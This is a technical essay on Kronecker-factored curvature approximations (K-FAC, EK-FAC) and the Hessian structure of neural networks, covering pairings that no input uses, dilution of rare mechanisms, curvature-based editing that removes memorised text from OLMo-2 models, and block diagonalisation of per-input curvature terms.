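A layer multiplies its input vector a by a weight matrix W to give s = Wa. Let g be the gradient, with respect to s, of the log-probability of a label sampled from the model. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is the outer product gaᵀ. Each weight's entry is the activation coming into it times the gradient at the output it feeds, so a weight has a nonzero gradient on an input only if both are nonzero.

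Written as one long vector, this gradient is a ⊗ g. The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the first array with that entry times the whole second array. The outer product of the gradient with itself is aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ, and the layer's block of the Fisher matrix is the mean of this over inputs and labels. Martens and Grosse (2015), who introduced K-FAC in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, average the two parts separately:

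E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ggᵀ] = A ⊗ S.

The eigenvectors of A ⊗ S are all the pairings of an eigenvector of A with an eigenvector of S, and each pairing's eigenvalue is the product of the two eigenvalues. Reshaped to match W, each pairing is a rank-one matrix that maps one direction of the layer's input to one direction of its output.

For a single input, K-FAC gives the layer's block exactly if the layer acts once per input, rather than once per token as in a transformer. Dangel and colleagues write the exact block as a sum of Kronecker products, one for each input and each vector passed back from the network's outputs. With one input, every term has the same factor aaᵀ, so the sum is a single Kronecker product. K-FAC's error within such a layer therefore comes entirely from averaging over inputs.

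The factored average is exact if the products of activations are uncorrelated with the products of gradients, as they are when activations and gradients are independent. It is also exact for a network of purely linear layers with squared loss, because the vectors passed back are then the same on every input. Martens and Grosse don't expect it to be exact under any realistic assumptions. They show that the error for a pair of weights is a sum of third- and fourth-order cumulants, statistics that are zero for jointly Gaussian variables. In a small digit classifier, the total error over four layers was 70% of an upper bound calculated from those cumulants. They consider the approximation fairly accurate in practice, at least for the matrix's coarse structure.

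But sparse mechanisms are far from Gaussian. Suppose a mechanism reads a direction that is present on 1% of inputs and writes to a direction that matters on the same 1%, both with strength 1. Its true average curvature is 0.01, but K-FAC multiplies the two rates and gets 0.0001.

### Pairings that no input uses

Let 60% of inputs have activation a₁ and gradient g₁, and the other 40% have a₂ and g₂, where a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular unit vectors and so are g₁ and g₂. The layer has two mechanisms, g₁a₁ᵀ and g₂a₂ᵀ. They are never co-active and have orthogonal directions, so the exact average keeps them apart, with eigenvalues 0.6 and 0.4. K-FAC's two factors both have eigenvalues 0.6 and 0.4, which give four products:

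| Reads | Writes | Share of inputs | True curvature | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | g₁ | 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| a₁ | g₂ | none | 0 | 0.24 |
| a₂ | g₁ | none | 0 | 0.24 |
| a₂ | g₂ | 40% | 0.40 | 0.16 |

A small change to W along g₂a₁ᵀ has no first-order effect on the network's predictions. On the 60% of inputs with activation a₁, it moves the layer's output along g₂, but the predictions on those inputs don't respond to movement in that direction. On the rest, a₁ is absent, so the layer's output doesn't change. Yet K-FAC assigns g₂a₁ᵀ and g₁a₂ᵀ each more curvature than the real second mechanism. Both columns total 1, so K-FAC has moved 48% of the curvature to these two directions, which have none.

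An exact average preserves flat directions, but K-FAC can assign them nonzero curvature. K-FAC can't create new ones, because every gradient a ⊗ g lies in the span of its eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues.

The problem gets worse with more mechanisms. With a hundred equally common mechanisms of this kind, K-FAC gives the same eigenvalue to all 10,000 pairings of an input with an output, though only 100 of them pair a mechanism's input with its own output. If the k-th most common mechanism has a frequency proportional to 1/k, the pairing of mechanism j's input with mechanism k's output gets an eigenvalue proportional to 1/(jk), so mechanism k's own pairing gets one proportional to 1/k². Given at least 99 mechanisms, 464 unused pairings then have larger eigenvalues than the tenth most common mechanism.

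### Correcting the eigenvalues

George, Laurent and colleagues (2018) proposed a correction called EK-FAC in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but replaces each product of eigenvalues with the mean square of the gradient's component along the corresponding eigenvector. In the example, this gives exactly the true values, 0.6, 0, 0 and 0.4. The correction takes one extra pass over the data, according to *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of methods for tracing predictions to training data.

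George and colleagues prove that, with K-FAC's eigenvectors fixed, no eigenvalues approximate the exact block better than EK-FAC's. They measure error by the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the exact block and its approximation, which stays the same when both matrices are rotated into K-FAC's eigenvectors. After that rotation, EK-FAC matches every diagonal entry of the exact block. The remaining error is in the off-diagonal entries, which no choice of eigenvalues affects. EK-FAC is therefore never worse than K-FAC by this measure.

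The off-diagonal entries can be large. If the shares in the example were 50% each, the exact block would have eigenvalues 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and its eigendecomposition would clearly separate the plane containing the two mechanisms from the unused directions. But A and S would each have two equal eigenvalues, so software could return any perpendicular axes for them. If both sets of axes were 45° away from the true ones, EK-FAC would assign 0.25 to all four pairings and could not distinguish the plane from the unused directions.

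EK-FAC can also fail without a tie. Suppose the shares are again 60% and 40%, but a₁ and a₂ are 60° apart, as they might be if two mechanisms read similar inputs and have different effects. The dot product of the two gradients, (a₁·a₂)(g₁·g₂), is still zero because g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular, so both gradients are eigenvectors of the exact block. But the eigenvectors of A must be perpendicular, and the leading one lies about 20° from a₁ and 40° from a₂. EK-FAC therefore splits each mechanism between two pairings, with eigenvalues of about 0.53 and 0.07 for the first mechanism and 0.24 and 0.16 for the second.

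Measurements show errors in both K-FAC's eigenvectors and its eigenvalues. For 250 weights in a small digit classifier, George and colleagues found the gradient's components much less correlated along K-FAC's eigenvectors than along the stored weights, so the eigenvectors are of some use. Hong and colleagues measured how much each step of the approximation contributed to K-FAC's total error relative to the full Hessian. Wrong eigenvectors and wrong eigenvalues within layers together accounted for about 70–78% of the total at every network width they tried. At a width of 64, the eigenvectors contributed 39% and the eigenvalues 35%. At the other widths, the eigenvalues contributed more than the eigenvectors, so correcting the eigenvalues removes most of the within-layer error there. K-FAC's eigenvectors were further from those of the exact blocks in deeper networks.

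### Mechanisms that span layers

K-FAC and EK-FAC normally treat each layer separately, so each of their eigenvectors lies in a single layer. If retrieving a fact uses weights in several layers, the retrieval mechanism must be split across eigenvectors from different layers.

The smallest example is the two-layer network f = w₂w₁x, with both weights equal to 1, squared loss and E[x²] = 1. Its exact Gauss-Newton matrix is [1 1; 1 1], the same as for a both-on input in the two-parameter model. The leading eigenvector, (1, 1), changes both layers together, and (1, −1) is a flat direction. Dropping the entries between layers leaves the identity matrix, which has the same curvature in every direction. Correcting the eigenvalues doesn't help, since 1 is already the right curvature for each weight on its own.

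K-FAC drops these entries because it was designed for training. An optimiser multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the curvature matrix, and the inverse has a different pattern from the matrix itself. Each entry of the inverse reflects how much one weight's gradient helps predict another's when all the rest are known, and the most helpful gradients are probably in the same layer. In their digit classifier, Martens and Grosse found that the inverse was roughly block-diagonal by layer, while the Fisher matrix was not, so the approximation is much better for choosing training steps than for finding eigenvectors. Keeping the blocks of the inverse between adjacent layers improved the approximation further. Hong and colleagues found that dropping the entries between layers accounts for a smaller share of the total error than the factorisation within layers, but that this share grows with depth.

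### Dilution

Even an exact average can hide rare mechanisms. If a mechanism is active on a fraction p of inputs and has curvature c on each of them, its average curvature is pc. A mechanism with curvature 1,000 on one input in a million has an average of 0.001. Another with curvature 1 on half of all inputs has an average of 0.5, although its curvature is a thousand times smaller where it is active. A researcher who sorts directions by average curvature would call the rare mechanism flat.

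If no other input uses the mechanism's reading or writing direction, K-FAC dilutes the mechanism twice, because both factors contain the rate p. Their product is p²c, or a billionth for the rare mechanism above. EK-FAC restores pc. If frequent mechanisms use the same two directions separately, K-FAC's value can instead be much too high.

Dilution makes it harder to list every mechanism, but it can also be useful. If mechanisms have lower average curvature the less often they are used, the flat end of the spectrum should contain whatever a network uses for only a few inputs, such as text it has memorised word for word.

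### Memorised text at the flat end

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tested this idea in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). They studied the OLMo-2 language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, whose training data is public. They also studied vision transformers, which are image classifiers built like language models, with 86 million parameters. They trained the vision transformers themselves and gave 10% of the training images random labels, which a model can fit only by memorising them.

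For the language models, they computed K-FAC's two factors for each weight matrix in the MLPs, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. They used about 20 million tokens of text and drew labels from the model, as the Fisher matrix requires. A sequence counted as memorised if the model, given 64 tokens from its training data, predicted the next 48 exactly.

They first compared how strongly memorised and ordinary text activate different parts of the spectrum. At the input to the MLP in layer 22 of the 7B model, activations along the flattest half of the eigenvectors were on average 23% stronger for memorised text. Along the top 10%, they were 26% stronger for ordinary text, and the bands in between fell in order between these two extremes. In the last layer of the image model, ordinary images activated the top 10% more than twice as strongly as memorised ones did. This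 comparison projects activations onto the eigenvectors of A and uses the gradients only to sort the eigenvectors. The differences in the language model are also modest, and both kinds of text activate both ends of the spectrum.

Merullo and colleagues then edited the weights. Let uᵢ be the eigenvectors of S, with eigenvalues λᵢ, and vⱼ those of A, with eigenvalues μⱼ. Any weight matrix W is a sum of terms Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ. The edit ranks these terms by λᵢμⱼ, keeps the highest until their λᵢμⱼ values add up to a chosen share of the total, and deletes the rest. They kept 60% of the total in two of the three MLP matrices of layers 23, 24 and 25 in the language model, and 75% in the MLPs of the first and last layers in the image model.

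This ranking uses plain K-FAC, without the eigenvalue correction, so it can rank unused pairings above mechanisms that are in use. In the two-mechanism example, an edit that kept 75% of the curvature would keep the first mechanism and both unused pairings, and delete the mechanism that serves 40% of inputs. With corrected eigenvalues, the same edit would keep both mechanisms. The ranking also ignores the size of Cᵢⱼ, even though K-FAC's estimate of how much deleting it changes the predictions is ½Cᵢⱼ²λᵢμⱼ.

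### What the edit removed

Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with two others. Balanced Subnet trains a mask that switches off individual weights, using examples of memorised text to forget and other text to keep. The other method, which needs no data, uses the singular value decomposition (SVD) to split a weight matrix into rank-one parts and deletes the smallest. The table gives the percentage of memorised passages that each model still reproduced exactly, for held-out training text and for famous historical quotations. It also gives perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better).

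| Model and edit | Training text | Quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 |
| 7B, K-FAC | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 |
| 7B, SVD | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.49 |
| 7B, Balanced Subnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5 | 98.5 | 23.19 |
| 1B, K-FAC | 2.8 | 27.7 | 26.53 |
| 1B, SVD | 3.2 | 39.6 | 26.94 |
| 1B, Balanced Subnet | 3.0 | 57.0 | 25.41 |

The K-FAC edit removed most of the recitation, including quotations that nobody had targeted, but it raised the 7B model's perplexity by 20%. Balanced Subnet did much worse on quotations, which it had not seen in training. The other two methods don't train on memorised text, but the researchers used memorised examples to choose which layers to edit.

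The SVD edit performs very close to K-FAC on the 7B model. It is slightly better on training text and perplexity, and slightly worse on quotations (by 1.4 points, or about seven of the 512 quotations). K-FAC has a clearer lead on quotations in the 1B model. The two edits used different layers and separately tuned settings, so these results don't show how the two sets of directions would compare under equal conditions. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the large singular directions of W may line up with the main directions of its input, but they didn't test this directly.

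The evidence for K-FAC is stronger in the image model. Both edits cut the share of memorised labels that the model reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. The model gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabelled training images after the K-FAC edit, compared with 58.9% after the SVD edit and 10.5% before either edit. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with K-FAC, but only to 67.8% with SVD.

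### Which abilities survived

The edit to the 7B model affected some abilities much more than others. As a share of the unedited model's score, Merullo and colleagues report:

| Type of task | Score retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

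Within mathematics, the edit mostly damaged calculation. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original model and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. Its score on a set of university-level mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions from the same benchmark hardly changed. Its score on evaluating Boolean expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, but its score on counting objects, which could also be considered a reasoning task, fell from 62.4% to 39.6%.

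The results for facts fit dilution best. The edited model lost little accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy on naming a company's chief executive dropped by 78%. The evidence on frequency is indirect, however, because the researchers ordered the kinds of fact by a measure related to how often subject and object appear together, and they took that measure from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

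Arithmetic is harder to explain by rarity, since sums are not obviously rare in training text. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised the sums, or that it may need narrow, precise directions to calculate them. They say they can only speculate about why some tasks depend more on the flat end.

### Dilution is not cancellation

Earlier work found that the loss is unusually sharp around individual memorised examples, so it may seem odd to look for memorisation in the flattest directions. Merullo and colleagues explain that the sharp directions of particular examples "point in different directions and largely cancel in the average". The directions do differ, but their curvatures cannot literally cancel, because the terms being averaged are positive semidefinite and so none has negative curvature in any direction. The same holds for K-FAC's factors, which are averages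 of aaᵀ and ggᵀ.

If a thousand inputs each have curvature 1 along their own direction, and these directions are all perpendicular, the average curvature matrix has a thousand eigenvalues of 0.001. They still sum to 1, so no curvature has cancelled. If all the inputs shared one direction, the average would have a single nonzero eigenvalue of 1. A rare direction looks flat because the average includes many inputs with no curvature along it. Off-diagonal entries can cancel, and so can gradients if they are averaged before taking outer products, but neither causes this flatness.

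Whether the curvature cancelled or was diluted affects what an edit can safely delete. If it had cancelled, the network wouldn't depend on these directions for any input. With dilution, the network may still depend on them just as strongly for a few inputs, which is why deleting them can destroy a memorised passage and leave most other text alone. Merullo and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that directions flat on average may have high curvature for a few data points.

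### Frequency, confidence and single mechanisms

The experiments are good evidence that the low-curvature end of K-FAC's spectrum contains a disproportionate share of what the models use for memorised text and uncommon facts, but weaker evidence that rare use is the reason. A direction's average curvature depends on how often inputs use it and on how large its curvature is on those inputs. Softmax makes that curvature small where the model is confident. A model that recites a passage probably gives the next token a very high probability, so a mechanism for reciting could have low curvature even on the passages that use it.

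The earlier findings about sharpness don't rule this out. Two of the studies that Merullo and colleagues cite measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the input rather than the parameters. Computing the per-input terms for memorised and ordinary text would show how much of the difference comes from rarity and how much from confidence.

The study doesn't test whether K-FAC separates one memory from another. The edit deletes a large set of pairings at once, and the activation measurements compare whole bands of the spectrum. K-FAC can sort common from rare at that scale even if every eigenvector mixes several mechanisms or is a pairing that no input uses. SVD performs almost equally well on the 7B model, which also suggests that an edit can work without its directions being individual mechanisms, since two different sets of directions can't both be the mechanisms. To show that one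 pairing is a mechanism, a researcher would have to delete it alone and find that particular passages fail while other, equally rare ones survive.

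## Block structure measured in trained and untrained networks

Plots of real curvature matrices often show clear blocks, which tend to match single neurons and outputs. The leading eigenvectors tend to match classes. Either pattern could come from separate mechanisms, but the neuron blocks also appear in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

### Blocks at random initialisation

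Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, computed the Hessian of a network with one hidden layer of eight ReLU neurons. They used random weights and 128 images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The largest entries fell into 108 blocks along the diagonal, one for the weights into each hidden neuron and one for the weights into each of the 100 outputs. The blocks appeared with both squared loss and cross-entropy.

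Within either layer, this Hessian equals Ḡ. The outputs are linear in the output layer's weights and piecewise linear in the hidden layer's, so the second derivatives that Gauss-Newton omits are zero there.

Some of the block structure follows from the network's architecture. Weights that feed only one output can't affect another, so with squared loss the block between the weights of two different outputs is exactly zero for any data. Softmax couples the outputs, but at random initialisation the C classes are about equally likely, so the relative coupling is only about 1/(C − 1).

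The hidden neurons all feed the same outputs, so the wiring doesn't separate them. Let vᵢ be the vector of neuron i's C outgoing weights. With squared loss, an input x on which neurons i and j both fire adds (vᵢ·vⱼ)xxᵀ to the block between them and ‖vᵢ‖²xxᵀ to neuron i's own block. The dot product is a sum of C terms with random signs, so its typical size grows like √C, while the squared length grows like C, so their ratio shrinks like 1/√C. The neurons decouple mainly because their effects on the outputs are nearly orthogonal. Gating contributes little, since two random neurons still fire together on about a quarter of the inputs.

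Dong and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem for Gaussian inputs and weights, in the limit where the number of inputs and the input dimension grow in fixed proportion. They compare blocks by their Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For hidden neurons, the ratio of off-diagonal to diagonal norms falls like 1/√C with either loss, where C is the number of classes. With squared loss and large C, their formulas give a ratio between 0.5/√C and 0.71/√C, depending on the proportion of inputs to dimensions, or 5–7% for 100 classes. For 128,000 classes, the vocabulary size of many recent language models, the ratio would be at most 0.2%, but the theorem covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, they conjecture that the number of output neurons in each layer plays the same role as C.

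The theorem also covers only random initialisation. It proves that a curvature matrix can have clear blocks before the network has learned anything.

A matrix can have clear blocks and still have eigenvectors that spread across several neurons. In a random network with many classes, the hidden neurons' own blocks are nearly alike, so their eigenvalues lie close together, and a coupling of 5% could easily exceed the gaps between them. Dong and colleagues measured the sizes of blocks but did not measure the directions of eigenvectors.

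Ronan Collobert reported block structure as early as 2004, for a network with ten hidden neurons and a two-class problem. He found blocks with cross-entropy but not with squared loss, and credited cross-entropy, using the argument from confident predictions described earlier. But the factor p(1 − p) in that argument shrinks the diagonal blocks too, and Dong and colleagues add that the blocks are present before training has made the classifier confident. Their own theory doesn't explain his result either, because it needs many classes and he had two. They saw no blocks when they tried two classes with cross-entropy on synthetic data, and they do not explain the discrepancy.

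They also cite reports of near-block-diagonal Hessians in transformers, including a one-layer model, GPT-2 and OPT-125M. Much of the interest comes from people who design optimisers. Adam-mini, for example, uses the block structure to halve the memory that the optimiser Adam needs. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the blocks reflect anything the network has learned.

### Training on random labels

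To see what training does, Dong and colleagues switched to synthetic data with 500-dimensional Gaussian inputs, ten for each of 500 classes, and labels assigned at random. They trained networks with eight hidden neurons until the loss stopped improving. The 508 blocks for neurons and outputs stayed visible throughout training with both losses. Since the networks could only memorise the random labels, blocks of this kind evidently don't depend on a meaningful task.

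With cross-entropy, one part of the matrix did change during training: the entries between the hidden weights and the output weights began with regular stripes, which faded. Dong and colleagues trace the stripes to a term containing the gap between the label and the predicted probability. Gauss-Newton omits the part of the Hessian that is multiplied by this gap, so the fading stripes aren't evidence of mechanisms separating in Ḡ.

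Another experiment used random weights and varied the number of clusters in the inputs separately from the number of classes. Blocks always appeared with 500 classes and never with two, however many clusters the inputs had. As explained above, neither layer's part of the matrix depends on the labels, so the number of classes can matter only because it sets the number of outputs. At initialisation, then, the blocks depend on the shape of the network rather than on how its data are grouped.

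### Outliers from class means

In networks with only thousands of parameters, Sagun and colleagues found as many large Hessian eigenvalues as there were classes. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, later found the same pattern in VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters. On datasets with ten classes, about ten eigenvalues were clearly separated from the bulk, the mass of eigenvalues near zero.

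To find out where these outliers came from, he split the Hessian into Ḡ and the remainder that Gauss-Newton omits, then removed each part in turn, which he calls a knock-out. Removing Ḡ eliminated the outliers, while removing the remainder left them in place and shrank the bulk considerably.

Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians*, had already explained how averaging produces the outliers. Consider a network with one output, and write each gradient in a class as the class mean μ plus a deviation. The deviations average to zero, so the average outer product over the class is

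E[ggᵀ] = μμᵀ + (covariance of the deviations).

Ḡ averages the outer products without first subtracting the mean μ, so it includes the term μμᵀ, which a covariance matrix would leave out. This term adds curvature only along the direction of μ, while the deviations from the mean can add curvature along many directions.

Suppose the gradients have an average squared length of 1, with 0.2 from the class mean and 0.8 from deviations around it. If the deviations are spread evenly over 1,000 directions, all perpendicular to the mean and to one another, the curvature is 0.2 along the mean and 0.0008 along each of the other directions, 250 times less. An outlier can therefore stand out clearly even though most of each gradient is specific to its input.

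For a softmax classifier, each image contributes one vector per possible label to the Gauss-Newton matrix. The vector is the gradient the loss would have if the image carried that label, scaled according to the network's probability for the label. With C classes, this gives C² groups of vectors, one for each combination of true class and possible label. In trained networks, the group means for the same true class lay close together. The C class means therefore dominated, and Papyan could estimate the C largest eigenvalues from the dot products between them. Across three architectures, three datasets and twenty training-set sizes, the true eigenvalues were slightly larger than the estimates.

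The later paper extended the knock-outs to these groups. Subtracting the part due to class means removed the C outliers. Subtracting the variation between possible labels within a class removed a separate group of roughly C² smaller eigenvalues, and subtracting the variation between images removed the main bulk. Papyan attributes the largest outlier to the mean over all classes, so its eigenvector doesn't belong to any one class.

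Knock-outs show that class means are enough to account for the outliers, but other divisions of the same matrix can pass the test too. Suppose a network uses one mechanism for heads, which gives half the dog pictures gradient v₁, and another for fur, which gives the other half gradient v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. Averaged over dogs, the curvature is ½ in every direction in their plane. Subtracting the class-mean part removes the curvature along v₁ + v₂ and leaves it along v₁ − v₂. Subtracting the head mechanism's part removes it along v₁ and leaves it along v₂. Both subtractions eliminate one of the two large eigenvalues, so the spectrum alone supports both explanations equally.

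There is better evidence that training creates the grouping by class. Papyan plotted the group means at several stages of training on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. After one pass through the data, the means clustered by possible label, meaning the network output they concerned. Later they clustered by the true class of the image, with the switch at around the 10th pass for one network and the 18th for another. The result is qualitative, because he judged the clusters by eye from two-dimensional maps of ten randomly chosen classes. But it suggests that a structure based on the network's outputs comes first and that training then replaces it.

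### A fixed eigenspace with free eigenvectors

*Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning* (Garrod and Keating, 2026) derives the outliers from neural collapse, a classifier's tendency late in training to give all the images in a class nearly the same internal features. Deep neural collapse is the same effect in several layers. In the version for squared loss, the class means in each layer are also orthogonal and equal in length.

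Their model keeps only the last few layers of a network and treats the features entering those layers as free variables, which training can set to any values. This stands in for an earlier part so flexible that it can produce any features the later layers need. The main theorem also assumes:

- linear layers, at least as wide as the number of classes K;
- squared loss and equally common classes;
- a sufficiently weak penalty on the size of the weights and features;
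- weights and features at a global optimum.

With ReLU layers, collapse isn't the global optimum, but the same conclusions hold for the best of the collapsed solutions.

Under these assumptions, the curvature matrix of each layer except the last has exactly K² nonzero eigenvalues, all equal. In one possible set of eigenvectors, each responds to the layer's input along one class's mean and changes the output along the mean of the same or another class, so ten classes give a hundred eigenvectors. The class means determine the hundred-dimensional space these eigenvectors span, but any orthogonal basis of that space is an equally valid set. Garrod and Keating use two of these bases. To reproduce Papyan's division into class and cross-class parts, they replace the separate output directions with the overall mean direction and differences between class means.

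This is an exact case of tied eigenvalues hiding a real block structure. All inputs in a class have the same features, so each input's term, G(x), contains only the K pairings that involve its class's mean. Parameter space therefore has one block per class, and no input activates more than one. Diagonalising Ḡ doesn't find these blocks because they all have the same eigenvalue. Reweighting one class's inputs, with the network held fixed, would separate its block from the others, but the K directions inside the block would still share an eigenvalue.

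Cross-entropy breaks some of the ties between eigenvalues. For a collapsed solution with ten classes and a very weak penalty, the nonzero eigenvalues are proportional to 1 (occurring once), 0.9 (nine times) and 0.1 (71 times). The theory uniquely determines only the eigenvector of the largest, which is an equal mixture of the matching pairings for all ten classes.

Garrod and Keating tested the squared-loss predictions on MNIST with a standard image network followed by several fully connected layers. For each pairing, they checked whether multiplying it by the layer's Hessian left its direction unchanged, as it would for an eigenvector. Neither this property nor the predicted hundred outliers were present at initialisation, but both appeared early in training. The results were similar but noisier with ReLU layers and an ordinary weight penalty.

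This test confirms the eigenspace better than it confirms the individual eigenvectors. If all hundred eigenvalues were equal, any mixture of pairings would pass as well as the pairings themselves. The trained network's eigenvalues still varied somewhat, so the test can partly distinguish between sets of directions, but under the theory that variation is noise.

### Coarse mechanisms, or outputs and labels?

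Both kinds of structure can arguably be called mechanisms. A ReLU neuron's weights affect the output on some inputs and not on others, which is all the definition requires. The same is true of the pairings that read a class's mean in the collapsed model. But the definition doesn't require a mechanism to be learned, so a random neuron satisfies it as well as a trained one. People who study mechanisms usually want to know how a network does its task, and the neuron blocks are poor evidence of that because they appear with random weights, survive training on random labels, and follow from the number of outputs.

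The class directions are better evidence of learned structure, since they emerge during training, but they are much less certain evidence of how the network classifies its inputs. Garrod and Keating's model treats features as free variables and contains no images. Their theorem would therefore give the same spectrum for a network that had memorised shuffled labels, provided its features collapsed in the same way. So a hundred outliers in a digit classifier are evidence that it separates ten classes, but tell us almost nothing about how it recognises a digit.

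The number of outliers also depends on how the data are labelled. If the ten digits were labelled only "odd" and "even", the pattern that Sagun and colleagues found would predict two leading outliers, even though the network might still need to recognise each digit separately. Their experiment can't show whether the leading directions follow the clusters or the labels, because they changed the number of clusters and the number of outputs together. Dong and colleagues varied the two separately, but only at random initialisation. Repeating that experiment with trained networks would answer the question.

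Three other controls would help to separate the two readings:

| Control | What stays the same | If the structure remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Architecture and inputs | It doesn't require learning |
| Retraining on shuffled labels | Architecture, inputs and number of classes | It doesn't require a real link between inputs and labels |
| Reweighting the inputs | The trained weights | It doesn't depend on one particular mix of data |

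Dong and colleagues found neuron and output blocks in networks with random weights, while Garrod and Keating found that the class-based eigenvectors were absent in such networks.

The second control requires retraining the network, because G(x) doesn't use the labels and shuffling them after training leaves Ḡ unchanged. The synthetic runs by Dong and colleagues come close to this control because their labels were random from the start, but they didn't train a matching network on meaningful labels, and they looked at blocks for neurons and outputs rather than at class outliers. A direct test would be to train the same network once on real labels and once on shuffled labels, until it fits each set, and then compare the number and directions of the leading eigenvectors. If the number matched but the directions differed, the number would reflect the labels, and only the directions could carry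 information about the task.

Reweighting can also separate mechanisms within a class. In the dog example, the equally weighted average has no preferred directions in the plane of the two mechanisms. If pictures that use the head mechanism get three times the weight of the others, the eigenvalues become 0.75 and 0.25, and the eigenvectors are the two mechanisms. The class mean, which looked like a natural unit when the researcher sorted images by label, is then no longer an eigenvector. A class direction that stays the same when the researcher reweights breeds, backgrounds and poses is a much better candidate for a single mechanism.

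## Recovering mechanisms from the per-input terms

Reweighting photographs by breed or background requires guessing which inputs share a mechanism. A researcher who has kept the per-input terms can weight them randomly instead. Random weighting is the first step of simultaneous block diagonalisation, a procedure for finding the common block structure of a set of matrices.

### One rotation for every matrix

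The procedure has four steps:

1. Multiply each G(x) by a random weight and add up the results.
2. Find the eigenvectors of this sum.
3. Rewrite every G(x) in the basis that the eigenvectors form.
4. Put two eigenvectors in the same group if any rewritten matrix has a nonzero entry between them. If one input couples the first to the second and another couples the second to the third, all three belong together.

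Each group spans one block. In the earlier example, half the gradients are (1, 1) and half are (1, −1). The equally weighted average of their outer products is the identity, so every direction is an eigenvector. With any two unequal weights, the eigenvectors of the sum are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Neither term couples them, so the procedure returns the two mechanisms as separate blocks. The gradients (1, 0) and (1, 1) share only the trivial block structure, and the procedure correctly returns a single block.

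Ba, Melnyk and colleagues (2024) show in *Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms* that drawing the weights uniformly from the unit sphere works with probability one. The eigenvectors of the weighted sum then give the finest joint block diagonalisation, whose blocks no further rotation can split. Some weights fail, such as the equal weights in the example, but they have measure zero. They also prove that any two finest decompositions have the same number of blocks, the same block sizes and the same contents, up to a rotation inside each block, so the researcher doesn't have to choose the number of blocks.

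The guarantee does not cover identical blocks. If two blocks, each of at least two dimensions, contain the same matrix on every input, every weighted sum has repeated eigenvalues, and its eigenvectors can mix the two blocks.

Noise is the more practical problem. Estimation error puts small entries everywhere, so the fourth step merges all the groups. Ba and colleagues therefore use a method by Maehara and Murota, which looks for a symmetric matrix A that almost commutes with every term, meaning that AG(x) and G(x)A differ by at most δ. If the terms have exact blocks, a matrix that multiplies one block by 1 and the next by 2 commutes with all of them. In the basis of A's eigenvectors, the (i, j) entry of AG(x) − G(x)A is (λᵢ − λⱼ)Gᵢⱼ, where λᵢ and λⱼ are eigenvalues of A. The coupling |Gᵢⱼ| is therefore at most δ/|λᵢ − λⱼ| on every input, so eigenvectors with well-separated eigenvalues lie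 in nearly separate blocks. The method also handles identical blocks.

Ba and colleagues developed their approach for functions rather than networks. They want to write a function of many variables as a sum of functions of a few variables each, such as h₁(x₁, x₂) + h₂(x₁, x₃), when this is possible only after a rotation. If the mixed second derivative of two variables is zero everywhere, no term needs to contain both. So they use the gradients to discard directions along which the function is constant, block-diagonalise its Hessians at many points, and then search inside each block for the rotation that leaves the fewest nonzero entries. The search is non-convex, and they prove that it reaches the best rotation only from a starting point close enough to it. The first two steps also apply to a network, with parameters in place of variables and inputs in place of points.

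### When no common blocks exist

Exact common blocks are fragile. A single input that uses two mechanisms merges their blocks unless their effects on the outputs are orthogonal, even if a million other inputs use the mechanisms separately. A chain of such inputs can merge a whole network into one block. Two mechanisms also merge if their directions are not exactly orthogonal, even at 89° apart.

Panahi, Amaya and colleagues (2021) tried the procedure on pairs of random networks in *Failure of the simultaneous block diagonalization technique*, hoping to make it easier to determine whether the nodes synchronise. The matrices that describe such networks always share one eigenvector, so they can always be split trivially into a one-dimensional block and a block containing the rest. For scale-free networks with 50 nodes, in which a few nodes have very many links, the procedure almost never did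 better than this. It did better on networks that were very sparse, very dense, or shared much of their structure, and they stress that it can be very useful in such special cases. Trained neural networks are not random, but a researcher would still need a specific reason to expect their per-input terms to have common blocks.

When directions overlap, the researcher can partly fix the problem by first rescaling the directions with nonzero curvature by Ḡ^(−½), which turns the average into the identity. If the mechanisms are linearly independent and each input uses only one, the rescaling makes them perpendicular, and random weights then separate them. This recovers both members of the earlier 60° pair, but it magnifies errors in low-curvature directions.

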